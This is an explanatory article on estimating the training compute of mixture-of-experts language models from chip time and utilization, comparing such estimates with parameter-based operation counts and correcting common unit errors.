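# Estimating the Training Compute of Mixture-of-Experts Models from Hardware Time, and Comparing Them with Dense Models

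## Training compute, sparse models and the two ways of estimating

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic needed to train a machine-learning model. It is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Forecasters use training compute to track the growth of AI, and some laws use it to decide which models face stricter rules. Developers often don't publish the figure, so outsiders have to estimate it. They can count operations from the model's design and the amount of training text, or estimate the total from the chips used and how long they ran. Both methods are simplest for dense models, which use all their parameters on every piece of text. Mixture-of-experts models, also known as sparse models, use only some of their parameters on each piece, which complicates both methods.

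Amounts of computation are measured in FLOP, and speeds in FLOP/s (FLOP per second). A chip running at 100 trillion FLOP/s for a day would perform 8.64 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Some papers instead use the petaflop/s-day, which is a day's work at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Most of a neural network's arithmetic consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research organisation's rulebook for its database of AI models, counts each such pair of operations as two FLOP, as chip makers usually do when they state speeds.

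### Six operations per parameter

A language model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are often parts of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) reports that a collection of 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word.

Training repeats two steps, a forward pass and a backward pass. In the forward pass, the model runs tokens through its layers and predicts the next token at each position. The loss is a number that measures how far off the predictions were. The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse and calculates how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The training program uses these results to adjust each parameter in the direction that reduces the loss.

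A very small layer is enough to show the cost. Suppose it turns three input numbers into two output numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of the three inputs, so the layer has six parameters. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 12 FLOP for the forward pass. (Strictly it is 10, because summing three numbers takes only two additions, but in a layer thousands of numbers wide the difference disappears.)

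The backward pass has two jobs in this layer:

- It finds the effect of each parameter on the loss. For each one it multiplies the input by the error signal at the output and adds the product to a running total, which costs 12 FLOP.
- It passes an error signal back to the previous layer. The signal for each input is a weighted sum of the two output signals, using the same six parameters, which costs another 12 FLOP.

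The total is 36 FLOP for six parameters and one token: two per parameter forward and four backward. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook, carries out the same derivation for matrices of any size. For a dense model with N parameters and D training tokens the result is

C ≈ 6ND

where C is training compute in FLOP. D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. On the standard schedule that Kaplan and colleagues used, 250,000 steps of 524,288 tokens, a model went through about 131 billion tokens, almost six times the size of the dataset. For 1.5 billion parameters, the size of their largest model, that schedule would cost 6 × 1.5 billion × 131 billion, or about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP.

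The factor of six is a fairly reliable approximation. Epoch AI analyzed the backward pass layer by layer and found that it can take one to three times as much compute as the forward pass. The ratio is lowest for a network's first layer, which has no earlier layer to send a signal to, and highest when batches are so small that updating the parameters adds noticeably to the total. It is close to two for deep networks trained with large batches, which include nearly all modern language models.

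The rule also omits the work of comparing tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text the model handles at once. For a typical design, How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of this omitted work to the counted work as the text length in tokens divided by eight times the model's width (the number of values representing each token). At a width of about 8,000, the two are equal only when the text reaches about 64,000 tokens.

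### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

Most current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with two main parts each. Attention lets a token draw on information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block then processes each token separately. A dense transformer has one feed-forward block per layer, and every token goes through it. A mixture-of-experts layer has several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small learned router that selects a few of them for each token.

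Mixtures of experts date from the early 1990s. The version that matters here comes from Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, who put sparse layers with up to thousands of experts inside a larger language model. A later and simpler example is Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, which Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtral of Experts*, describe in detail. Each of its layers has eight experts and uses two per token:

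1. The router multiplies the token's vector (the list of numbers that represents it) by a small matrix. This produces eight scores, one per expert.
2. The router keeps the two highest scores and drops the other six.
3. A function known as softmax turns the two scores into positive weights that add up to one. Scores of 2.0 and 1.0, for instance, become weights of 0.73 and 0.27.
4. The two chosen experts process the vector, and the layer adds up their outputs in those proportions.

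In symbols, the output for a token x is

y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

where the sum runs over the chosen experts, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i and gᵢ(x) is its weight. The other six experts would have a weight of zero, so the computer skips them, and that is where the saving comes from. The next token may go to a different pair, and each layer makes its own choice.

The router is trained by backpropagation along with the rest of the model. Shazeer and colleagues found that it kept choosing the same few experts, which then trained faster and were chosen even more often. They added a penalty to the loss to spread the work more evenly. Uneven routing can hurt the model's quality, and it can also increase chip time, because experts are often on different chips and an overloaded chip can delay the others.

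For example, suppose each token is a vector of 1,000 numbers, and each feed-forward block expands it to 4,000 numbers and shrinks it back to 1,000. One block then has 1,000 × 4,000 + 4,000 × 1,000 = 8 million parameters. The router needs only 1,000 parameters per expert.

| Toy layer | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dense block | 8.0 million | 8.0 million | 48 million |
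| 8 experts, 2 used | 64.0 million | 16.0 million | 96 million |
| 64 experts, 2 used | 512.1 million | 16.1 million | 96 million |

Total parameters are all those the layer stores, and active parameters are the ones it uses on a single token. Going from 8 experts to 64 makes the layer eight times larger but leaves the arithmetic per token almost unchanged. Mixtral has 47 billion total parameters and 13 billion active ones. It uses two of its eight experts for each token, but the active share is 28% rather than 25% because every token also uses the attention parameters and some others.

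For a sparse model, the N in 6ND should be the number of active parameters, and Epoch AI applies that correction in its database. This number has to be looked up for each model because no fixed ratio of active to total parameters holds across designs. Developers vary the size of the experts, their number and how many each token uses, and *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) points out that each such change alters the active parameters and FLOP per token. Published active counts also need care, because they can include parameters that involve almost no arithmetic. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) compares a dense and a sparse model with 1.01 billion total parameters each. The sparse model has 302 million active parameters, but nearly a third of them are in a table used only to look up each token's vector.

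### The two estimates

The operation count is the rule above with active parameters in it:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The hardware estimate uses none of these quantities:

training compute ≈ number of chips × running time in seconds × peak speed × utilization

Peak speed is the maximum FLOP/s that the chip's maker says it can reach, and utilization is the share of that peak the training run achieved. A chip with a peak of 100 trillion FLOP/s that averages 40 trillion has a utilization of 40%. Real runs fall well short of the peak, mostly because chips wait for data from memory or from each other.

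Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a 2022 guide, uses Image GPT, an OpenAI model that generates images, as an example. OpenAI reported that one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to running one Nvidia V100 graphics processor (GPU) for 2,500 days. A V100 has a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP/s in the number format that OpenAI probably used. With an assumed utilization of 30%, the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both the number format and the utilization are assumptions, because OpenAI published neither.

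In 2018, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez set out the two methods in OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as *AI and Compute*. They counted operations where a paper gave enough detail, used GPU time where it did not, and did both where they could. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, trained for five to six days on two GPUs. At an assumed utilization of 33%, this gave 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, against 0.0054 from counting operations. The methods agreed less closely for a project that searched automatically for good network designs, where GPU time gave 31 petaflop/s-days and the operation count gave 22. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three. When Epoch AI later compared the methods on a few models, the estimates differed by at most a factor of 1.7.

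That is decent agreement, but it depends heavily on the utilization figure. A hardware estimate is proportional to the assumed utilization, and the assumptions have varied. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) often assumed 10% for its dataset. The guide from the same year recommends 30% for large language models, which would triple the estimate. Epoch AI now considers 30 to 50% typical of large training runs and prefers operation counts whenever the inputs exist. None of the models for which OpenAI showed both calculations was a mixture of experts.

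Nobody would need either method if developers published their models' training compute. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks them to, arguing that the figures would help to separate the effect of scale from that of better algorithms. But disclosure has mostly declined. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and found training compute among the topics on which they disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. A redesign of the index may explain some of the drop, but it doesn't explain why AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 and no figure in 2025.

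According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), parameter counts, dataset sizes and training times are not public for several of the largest recent models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Without these figures, neither formula can be used, and Epoch AI may have to infer compute from benchmark scores. The European Commission (2025) lists the same two methods, a hardware-based and an architecture-based approach, in its guidelines for general-purpose AI models.

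### Three sizes for one training run

With a dense model, parameters, operations and chip time usually tell a similar story about how big a training run was. With a sparse model they can point in opposite directions, as the 2017 experiments already showed. Shazeer and colleagues trained a sparse model on 829 million words of news text and compared it with the dense model that held the best previously published result on the same data. After ten passes over the text the sparse model predicted slightly better. (Both were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.)

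| | Sparse model | Dense model | Sparse relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, without embedding and output layers | 4,303 million | 151 million | 28 times as many |
| Multiply-adds per word, forward pass, without the output layer | 8.9 million | 151 million | one seventeenth |
| GPU-hours for ten passes | 240 | 1,888 | one eighth |

Putting the 4.3 billion parameters into 6ND would overstate the compute in those layers almost 500-fold. GPU-hours give a much better estimate, but the saving they show is about half the saving shown by multiply-adds. This is partly because the multiply-adds leave out the output layer, and partly because the sparse model ran more slowly, averaging 0.74 trillion FLOP/s per GPU compared with the dense model's 1.09 trillion on the same type of chip. An outsider who knew only the GPU-hours and assumed the dense model's speed would have overestimated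 the sparse model's compute by nearly 50%. How large is that error for sparse models that train on thousands of chips, and can an outsider correct for it?

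## Turning core-years and chip-hours into operations

Utilization is only one input to a hardware estimate. Errors in the others are often larger, and they affect dense and sparse models alike.

Suppose a developer reports one core-year on a TPU v3, the third generation of Google's own AI processor. According to Google Cloud's *TPU v3*, a documentation page, each chip has two cores and a peak speed of 123 trillion FLOP/s, so one core accounts for 61.5 trillion. A year has 365 × 24 × 3,600 seconds, or about 31.5 million. With an assumed utilization of 33%, the figure OpenAI used in 2018, the core-year comes to

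31.5 million seconds × 61.5 trillion FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Chip-hours convert to operations the same way, with 3,600 seconds to the hour. Nvidia's H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, so a million H100-hours at 40% utilization is about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Cores, chips and boards

Chip time and peak speed have to refer to the same piece of hardware. This is easy to get wrong with TPUs, because people use "TPU" for both the chip and the board that Google mounts several chips on. The tutorial *Cloud TPU* (Chao and Saeta, 2019) lists the TPU v3 board with 128 GB of memory and a speed of 420 trillion FLOP/s. Each chip has 32 GB, so the board holds four chips and eight cores. Google Cloud calls a single TPU v3 board "v3-8", after its eight cores.

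Papers can also be imprecise about whether they are counting chips or cores. *GShard* (Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) describes how Google trained a sparse translation model with 600 billion parameters on 2,048 TPU v3 units. It calls these units "accelerators" in the abstract, "devices" in the introduction and "cores" in the caption that gives the training compute. A reader who took the accelerators for chips would double the estimate. The reported total of 22 core-years shows that they were cores, since 2,048 cores running for four days make 22.4 core-years.

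Epoch AI's guidance has a similar ambiguity. Its example of chip time converts "128 TPUv3 instances for two days" into 256 chip-days. If the instances were v3-8 devices, the smallest configuration that Google Cloud lists, the correct figure would be 1,024. For papers that don't name their hardware, Epoch AI's 2022 guide suggests average peak speeds by year. Its 16-bit figure for both 2019 and 2020 is 420 trillion FLOP/s, which is exactly the rating of a TPU v3 board and more than three times the speed of a V100. The figure is probably the board's rating, in which case it is much too high for a single chip.

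Google's own two figures don't quite match either. Four chips at 123 trillion FLOP/s would make 492 trillion per board, not 420 trillion. The chip's design supports the higher figure. A TPU v3 chip has four matrix units, each a grid of 128 × 128 multipliers that performs 16,384 multiply-adds per clock cycle. At two operations per multiply-add and 940 million cycles per second, the total is

4 × 16,384 × 2 × 940 million ≈ 123 trillion FLOP/s

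The difference is only about 17%, which is small compared with the cost of mistaking a chip for a board.

### Which peak speed to use

A chip usually has several peak speeds because it can do more operations per second on numbers with fewer bits. FP32 uses 32 bits per number, FP16 and BF16 use 16, and FP8 uses 8. BF16 covers the same range of magnitudes as FP32 with less precision, but is precise enough for most of the arithmetic in training. The TPU v3's matrix units multiply in BF16 and add the products in FP32. Its peak of 123 trillion FLOP/s is for BF16, so there is little doubt about which peak speed to use.

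GPUs leave more room for error. In the guide's averages for 2021, peak speed is about 65 trillion FLOP/s in FP32 and 366 trillion in FP16, almost six times as high. When a paper doesn't mention the format, Epoch AI suggests assuming FP32 for work before 2019 and a 16-bit format for large models from companies, which have the engineers and the financial incentive to use the faster arithmetic. These assumptions are sensible, but some cases remain uncertain. MedBERT, a medical language model, trained for a week on one V100, and its developers reported neither the number format nor whether they used the chip's tensor cores, special units for fast matrix multiplication. Epoch AI puts the resulting uncertainty at a factor of four.

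Newer models raise the same problem with FP8. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay on growth in AI computing, estimates that the largest training runs of 2024 used about 100,000 H100s and possibly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in BF16. In FP8, the same chips would have performed about twice as many operations. Epoch AI's database counts an operation in any format as one operation, so an outsider who guesses the wrong format could be off by up to a factor of two. The error may be smaller, since a run can use FP8 for some operations and BF16 for the rest.

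Nvidia's datasheet for the A100 lists two speeds for 16-bit arithmetic, 312 trillion and 624 trillion FLOP/s. The lower speed is the right one for both dense and mixture-of-experts models. The higher speed assumes structured sparsity, in which two of every four neighbouring parameters are zero and the chip skips them. According to Epoch AI's guide, this speed is relevant only to running finished models. Structured sparsity is unrelated to mixtures of experts, though people call both "sparse". A mixture-of-experts model skips whole experts, but the experts it uses are ordinary matrices full of non-zero numbers.

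Two estimates can disagree even when every input is correct, because they count multiply-adds differently. Some profilers, programs that record a model's operations, count a multiply-add as one operation instead of two because the chip carries it out with a single instruction. Anyone comparing such a count with a hardware estimate has to double the count first.

### What the reported time covers

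Even an exact chip-hour count needs a description of the work it covers. The 2022 guide recommends counting the final model's pre-training (the long first stage on a large dataset) and fine-tuning (later training on a smaller one). It leaves out earlier trial versions, partly because developers seldom report them. Epoch AI's database uses a narrower total and lists fine-tuning in a separate column. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission expects developers to include synthetic data generation as well as pre-training and fine-tuning. The same records could therefore produce three different totals, each correct for its purpose.

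It is hard to know how much computation the trial runs add. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) note that developers often need many attempts before the final run, but that it isn't practical to repeat a month-long run many times, so developers probably experiment on smaller tasks. Their only indication of the amount comes from an automated machine learning project, where exploration used about as much computation as the final training. If that were typical, chip time for the final run would cover only about half the total.

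Outsiders can also overestimate how much computation trial runs used. Strubell and colleagues estimated the energy Google had used in an automated search for a better transformer design. They assumed that the search trained full-size models, but it used a small substitute task. Patterson and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, found the energy estimate 18.7 times too high, even before allowing for Google's efficient data centers.

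Interruptions are a smaller problem. When a run crashes, it restarts from the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps since then. Multiplying the number of chips by the calendar days therefore counts the repeated steps and any idle time. This does not matter if the utilization figure is an average over the same period, but a figure measured while the chips were running smoothly would make the estimate too high. Published times may also be rounded. Lepikhin and colleagues give four days for their largest model, and Patterson and colleagues later gave 3.1 days for the same model.

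### A forum estimate and its repair

Several of these mistakes come together in *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a 2021 post on the AI Alignment Forum by a user called alexlyzhov. The post used rough compute estimates for recent models to argue that growth in training compute had slowed since 2018. A comment below it shows the working. For the sparse model with 600 billion parameters, the calculation was

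22 years × 31.5 million seconds × 420 trillion FLOP/s × 0.25 × 0.33 = 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

The 0.25 is there because one core is a quarter of a TPU board. The other numbers are the core-years, the seconds in a year, the board's speed and the assumed utilization.

The result is ten times too low, even using the commenter's own inputs. Twenty-two years are 694 million seconds. A quarter of 420 trillion FLOP/s is 105 trillion, and 33% of that is 34.65 trillion. Multiplying 694 million seconds by 34.65 trillion FLOP/s gives 2.4 × 10²² FLOP, so the commenter seems to have dropped a power of ten.

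The 0.25 is also wrong. A TPU v3 board has four chips but eight cores, so a core is an eighth of a board. The commenter's speed of 105 trillion FLOP/s per core compares with 61.5 trillion in Google's documentation, which makes it 1.7 times too high. With both mistakes fixed, the estimate is

694 million seconds × 61.5 trillion FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 1.4 × 10²² FLOP

An eighth of the board's rating, 52.5 trillion FLOP/s, would give 1.2 × 10²² instead.

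The same two mistakes affect the comment's estimate for the dense translation model that Lepikhin and colleagues trained for comparison, which has 2.3 billion parameters and took 235.5 core-years to train. The estimate for a third Google model, the chatbot Meena, is multiplied correctly but is based on the wrong core. The corrected figures below all use 61.5 trillion FLOP/s per core and 33% utilization.

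| Model | Core-years | FLOP as printed | FLOP from the comment's own factors | FLOP after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse translation model, 600 billion parameters | 22 | 2.4 × 10²¹ | 2.4 × 10²² | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Dense translation model, 2.3 billion parameters | 235.5 | 2.6 × 10²² | 2.6 × 10²³ | 1.5 × 10²³ |
| Meena, 2.6 billion parameters | 168 | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.8 × 10²³ | 1.1 × 10²³ |

These errors barely affect the comparison between the two translation models. The dense one took 10.7 times as many core-years, and the printed compute figures differ by about the same ratio because both contain the same mistakes. The comparison with Meena is wrong, however. Meena's printed figure is seven times that of the dense translation model, but after correction the dense model's figure is 40% higher than Meena's. Comparing core-years would have been enough to reveal the problem, because all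 three models ran on the same kind of chip and the comment assumed the same utilization for each.

Another reader of the post did notice a hardware mix-up in the estimate for AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II. The published description was of 12 agents, each trained on 32 TPUs for 44 days. The commenter assumed the TPUs were boards and calculated 2 × 10²³ FLOP. According to a correction in the thread, they were chips, which lowers the estimate to 6 × 10²² FLOP.

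An older estimate of AlphaStar's training compute, also quoted in the thread, was 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It used figures from a DeepMind blog post, 14 days of training and 16 TPUs per agent, and assumed that each of 600 agents trained for the full 14 days. The commenter thought the 14 days covered the whole project, with agents joining one after another. The highest and lowest estimates in the thread differed by a factor of 40, mostly because of different readings of how many chips had run for how long. Utilization, which people tend to worry about most, accounted for a factor of only 1.5 (50% in the older estimate and 33% in the newer ones).

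### Checking the method on Meena

Meena is a useful test because Google later published a compute figure for it. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, trained the model for 30 days on 2,048 TPU v3 cores, or 5.31 billion core-seconds. The repaired method gives

5.31 billion seconds × 61.5 trillion FLOP/s × 0.33 ≈ 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP

Patterson and colleagues report 1.12 × 10²³ operations, a difference of 4%. Treating a core as a quarter of a board, as the forum comment did, gives a figure 64% above Google's.

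The close match is partly luck. Patterson and colleagues measured an average speed of 42.3 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which is 34.4% of the peak, so the assumption of 33% was nearly right. They also calculated their total by multiplying chips, time and speed, with the same 30 days and the same hardware, so the agreement confirms the speed per core but can't reveal a mistake in the chip time.

Counting operations provides a more independent check. Adiwardana and colleagues estimate that Meena processed about 10 trillion tokens, going through its dataset 164 times. The rule of six operations per parameter and token gives 6 × 2.6 billion × 10 trillion, or 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, about 40% more than Google's figure. We would expect an overestimate, because the rule assumes that every token passes through every parameter. Meena has separate parts for reading the conversation so far and for writing the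 reply. Most of its parameters are in the second part, and tokens from the earlier conversation skip much of the computation there. The token count is also approximate, since it relies on training steps of "about 1 second".

### How large the errors get

The common mistakes differ a good deal in size.

| Mistake | Approximate error |
|---|---|
| Taking TPU v3 cores for chips, or chips for cores | 2 times |
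| Using a datasheet speed that assumes structured sparsity | 2 times |
| Comparing a count of multiply-adds with a count of single operations | 2 times |
| Assuming BF16 for a run in FP8, or the reverse | up to 2 times |
| Taking TPU v3 chips for boards, or boards for chips | 4 times (3.4 with the 420 trillion rating) |
| Not knowing the number format or whether a V100's tensor cores were in use | 4 times |
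| Misplacing a power of ten | 10 times |

Reading cores as chips and also using the sparsity speed would make an estimate four times too high, because mistakes in the same direction multiply. Mistakes in opposite directions partly cancel, as in the forum comment, where a result ten times too low and a speed 1.7 times too high left the printed figure about six times too low.

Epoch AI attaches one of three labels to the entries in its database. Each stands for a range that should contain the true value with 90% probability:

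- "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way. An estimate belongs here if the developer reported every input, or if the only assumption is a typical utilization of 30 to 50%.
- "Likely" means within a factor of 10. MedBERT's unknown number format puts it in this group.
- "Speculative" means within a factor of 31. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 is an example, because the training time and hardware come from secondhand reports.

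The 31 comes from spacing the ranges evenly on a logarithmic scale, at 10^0.5, 10^1 and 10^1.5. Each model gets a single label for its compute, parameter count and dataset size, based on whichever is least certain, so a wide range doesn't always mean that the compute estimate is poor.

For the sparse translation model, a factor of 3 around the repaired 1.4 × 10²² FLOP gives a range of 4.7 × 10²¹ to 4.2 × 10²². The printed 2.4 × 10²¹ falls outside that range. Fixing the multiplication but not the core error gives 2.4 × 10²², which falls inside it. An estimate can therefore be within the "Confident" range and still contain a unit error. Such an error matters much more in a comparison of two similar models than on a plot covering many powers of ten.

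## Utilization: the share of peak speed a training run achieves

An outsider can look up a chip's peak speed. Utilization is harder to find because it depends on the model, software and cluster, and few developers publish it. The figures they do publish may refer to either of two quantities.

### MFU and HFU

Model FLOPs utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires. Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chips perform, including work they do twice. For sparse models, Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, calculate MFU from active parameters:

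MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

HFU = (operations performed per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak speed)

The two differ mainly because of activation recomputation, a technique for saving memory. The backward pass uses the intermediate results of the forward pass, or activations, and a large model produces more of them than the chips can hold. With full recomputation, the chips keep only the activations at the start of each layer, then run the layer forward again to recover the rest when the backward pass reaches it. This extra forward pass adds two operations per parameter and token, so the chips perform 8ND operations where the model requires only 6ND.

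Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, measured the effect on a dense model with 530 billion parameters, running on 2,240 Nvidia A100s. With full recomputation, MFU was 42.1%. About a quarter of the chips' operations were repeats, which MFU doesn't count, so HFU was about 56%. They then changed the software to recompute only a few steps inside attention, which take up a lot of memory but need little arithmetic. MFU rose to 54.2% because the chips repeated less work, while HFU stayed at about 55%.

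Multiplying chip time by peak speed and MFU gives the compute the model required, which 6ND also estimates. Using HFU instead gives the number of operations the chips performed, which can be a third higher. Comparing a hardware estimate with an operation count such as 6ND therefore requires MFU.

MFU usually describes training steps while they are running, whereas chip-hours often include interruptions. Sarkar and colleagues correct for the difference with a separate factor called goodput, the share of the allotted time that goes into training:

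training compute = chip time × peak speed × MFU × goodput

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sparse model with 501 billion total parameters and 23.4 billion active ones. Its training run had an MFU of 21% when running steadily and 18% once the slow periods after restarts were included. This correction is equivalent to a goodput of about 86%.

### What slows a sparse model down

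The experts' arithmetic can run fast. In the translation models that Lepikhin and colleagues trained on TPU v3 chips, the large matrix multiplications in the feed-forward layers reached more than 85% of peak speed. Attention reached a little over 30%, because its speed is limited by memory access when texts are short. Sparse layers add several more steps, most of which take time but do no arithmetic that is included in MFU.

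The largest of these is usually communication. A developer spreads the experts over many chips, so each sparse layer has to send every token's vector to the chips that hold its experts and then send the results back. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a report on the company's training software, gives the amount each chip sends on the outward trip as roughly

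T × K × h × (P − 1)/P

where T is the number of tokens on the chip, K the number of experts per token, h the length of a token's vector and P the number of chips that share the experts. With 4,096 tokens, eight experts per token, vectors of 7,000 numbers and 64 chips, each chip sends about 226 million numbers, or 450 MB in a 16-bit format. That is for one layer in one direction.

Lepikhin and colleagues found that this exchange took 16% of layer time with 128 experts and 36% with 2,048, when the number of TPU cores grew along with the number of experts. The rise follows from the layout of the network. With D devices in a two-dimensional grid, the total amount of data grows in proportion to D, and each piece travels about √D steps. The number of links also grows in proportion to D, so the time needed grows as

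D × √D ÷ D = √D

Sixteen times as many devices should therefore make the exchange take four times as long, and the measured factor was 3.75. The layers as a whole took only 1.7 times as long, because the expert arithmetic on each device stayed the same. These numbers are consistent, since 16% × 3.75 ÷ 1.7 is 35%.

On GPUs, utilization depends heavily on how many GPUs share the fastest links. NVIDIA tested DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, with its experts spread over 64 GPUs. In an H100 cluster, only eight GPUs share the fastest links, so tokens have to move between machines. With standard communication software, this exchange would take nearly half of each training step. Better software shortens the exchange and runs much of what remains at the same time as other work. In NVIDIA's newer GB200 systems, 72 GPUs share the fast links, so all 64 fit inside one group.

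Uneven load also slows training. Lepikhin and colleagues limited the imbalance by giving each expert a fixed capacity. Suppose the router sends each of 1,024 tokens to two of 128 experts, which makes 2,048 assignments, or 16 places per expert. If an expert receives only ten tokens, six places stay empty and the chip multiplies zeros. If 20 tokens are assigned to it, four of those assignments are dropped, and a token that loses both its assignments passes through the layer unchanged. Across all experts, the number of empty places equals the number of dropped assignments, so the chips always do the arithmetic of two experts per token, although some tokens get less. Newer systems often remove the capacity limit, which avoids this padding, but the matrix sizes then change from step to step, and the GPU may have to wait for instructions from the CPU.

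Small matrix multiplications are inefficient even without communication. GPUs process a matrix in rectangular tiles and pad incomplete tiles with zeros. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, measured the extra operations this causes for square matrices on H100 and GB200 chips. When the dimensions were at least 4,096 and fitted the tiles well, padding added 2 to 3% on average. Below 512, it could add more than 50%. A model that divides its feed-forward layers into hundreds of small experts produces many small multiplications, with many short tasks between them. NVIDIA found that matrix multiplication took up about 70% of running time in Meta's dense Llama 3 405B, but less than 50% in DeepSeek-V3.

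Routing, which involves choosing experts and rearranging the tokens, still takes about 9% of layer time in NVIDIA's software after optimization. Lepikhin and colleagues rearranged the tokens by matrix multiplication, which TPUs do well. Their matrix had a row for each place at an expert and a column for each token, with a one wherever a token belonged in a place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this matrix by the token vectors copies each vector to the right place. Almost all the multiplications are by zero, but the chips still perform them, so HFU includes them and MFU doesn't.

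Finally, a sparse model must store all its experts, even though each token uses only a few. This leaves less memory for activations and can force the chips to recompute them. Recomputation took 28% of processor cycles in the 36-layer models of Lepikhin and colleagues, and none in the 12-layer and 24-layer models, which fitted in memory. An extra forward pass accounts for two of the eight operations in 8ND, or 25%, so the 36-layer models probably repeated nearly the whole forward pass.

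### Early measurements

Despite these costs, early sparse models did not always run more slowly than dense ones. Patterson and colleagues collected average speeds for five large language models from 2019 and 2020. The peak speed is 123 trillion FLOP/s for a TPU v3 chip and 125 trillion for an Nvidia V100.

| Model | Type | Chip | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's translation model, 600 billion parameters | Sparse | TPU v3 | 48.0 | 39% |
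| T5, 11 billion | Dense | TPU v3 | 45.6 | 37% |
| Meena, 2.6 billion | Dense | TPU v3 | 42.3 | 34% |
| Switch Transformer, 1.5 trillion | Sparse | TPU v3 | 34.4 | 28% |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | Dense | V100 | 24.6 | 20% |

By measured speed, the fastest and slowest of the four Google models were both sparse. Google's speeds come from a profiler that counts the operations the chips performed, so the percentages of peak are closer to HFU than to MFU. The translation model's 48.0 trillion operations per second probably includes its recomputation and the multiplications by zero. If the recomputed operations ran at the average speed, leaving them out would reduce the figure to about 34.6 trillion, or 28% of peak. T5 and Meena may also have repeated work, so the ranking by MFU is unknown.

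Profilers can also miscount. Marius Hobbhahn, whose experiments Epoch AI published, trained 13 image classifiers on a single Nvidia P100 and found that most used 30 to 75% of its peak speed. His profiler counted one operation in one network 16 times and missed other operations. Two networks appeared to use less than 4% of the peak, which he attributed to counting errors. Most of his results are higher than those in the table, as one would expect for small models trained without communication between chips.

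Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute cites Patterson and colleagues for utilizations of 39% for the sparse translation model and 25% for GPT-3. The 39% is correct, but the GPT-3 figure should be about 20%. The V100s ran at 24.6 trillion FLOP/s out of a peak of 125 trillion, or 19.7%, and a footnote by Patterson and colleagues also puts the V100 at 20% of its peak. The guide doesn't show a calculation, but most likely someone read 24.6 trillion FLOP/s as 24.6%. Using 25% would make a hardware estimate of GPT-3's training compute about 27% too high.

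### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

On newer chips, dense models have run both faster and slower than sparse ones. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data, reports training its language models at 558 trillion FLOP/s per H100. That is 56% of the chip's 16-bit peak, though the figure would be an HFU if the observed speed included recomputed operations. *Mecellem Models* (2026), on models for Turkish law, reports a median MFU of only 20.3 to 20.7% for Qwen3-1.7B and 18.7% for Qwen3-4B, two small dense models from Alibaba. Qwen3-1.7B ran on as many as 400 H100s in one phase, which may have left too little work for each chip.

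NVIDIA's benchmarks cover DeepSeek-V3 and the sparse model Qwen3-235B. In the table below, the 16-bit peak is 989 trillion FLOP/s for an H100 and 2,500 trillion for a GB200. The FP8 peaks are twice as high.

| Model | Chip | Format | Trillion FLOP/s per chip | Share of 16-bit peak | Share of FP8 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | H100 | BF16 | 320 | 32% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | H100 | FP8 | 368 | 37% | 19% |
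| Qwen3-235B | GB200 | BF16 | 750 | 30% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | GB200 | FP8 | 919 | 37% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | BF16 | 857 | 34% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GB200 | FP8 | 1,048 | 42% | 21% |

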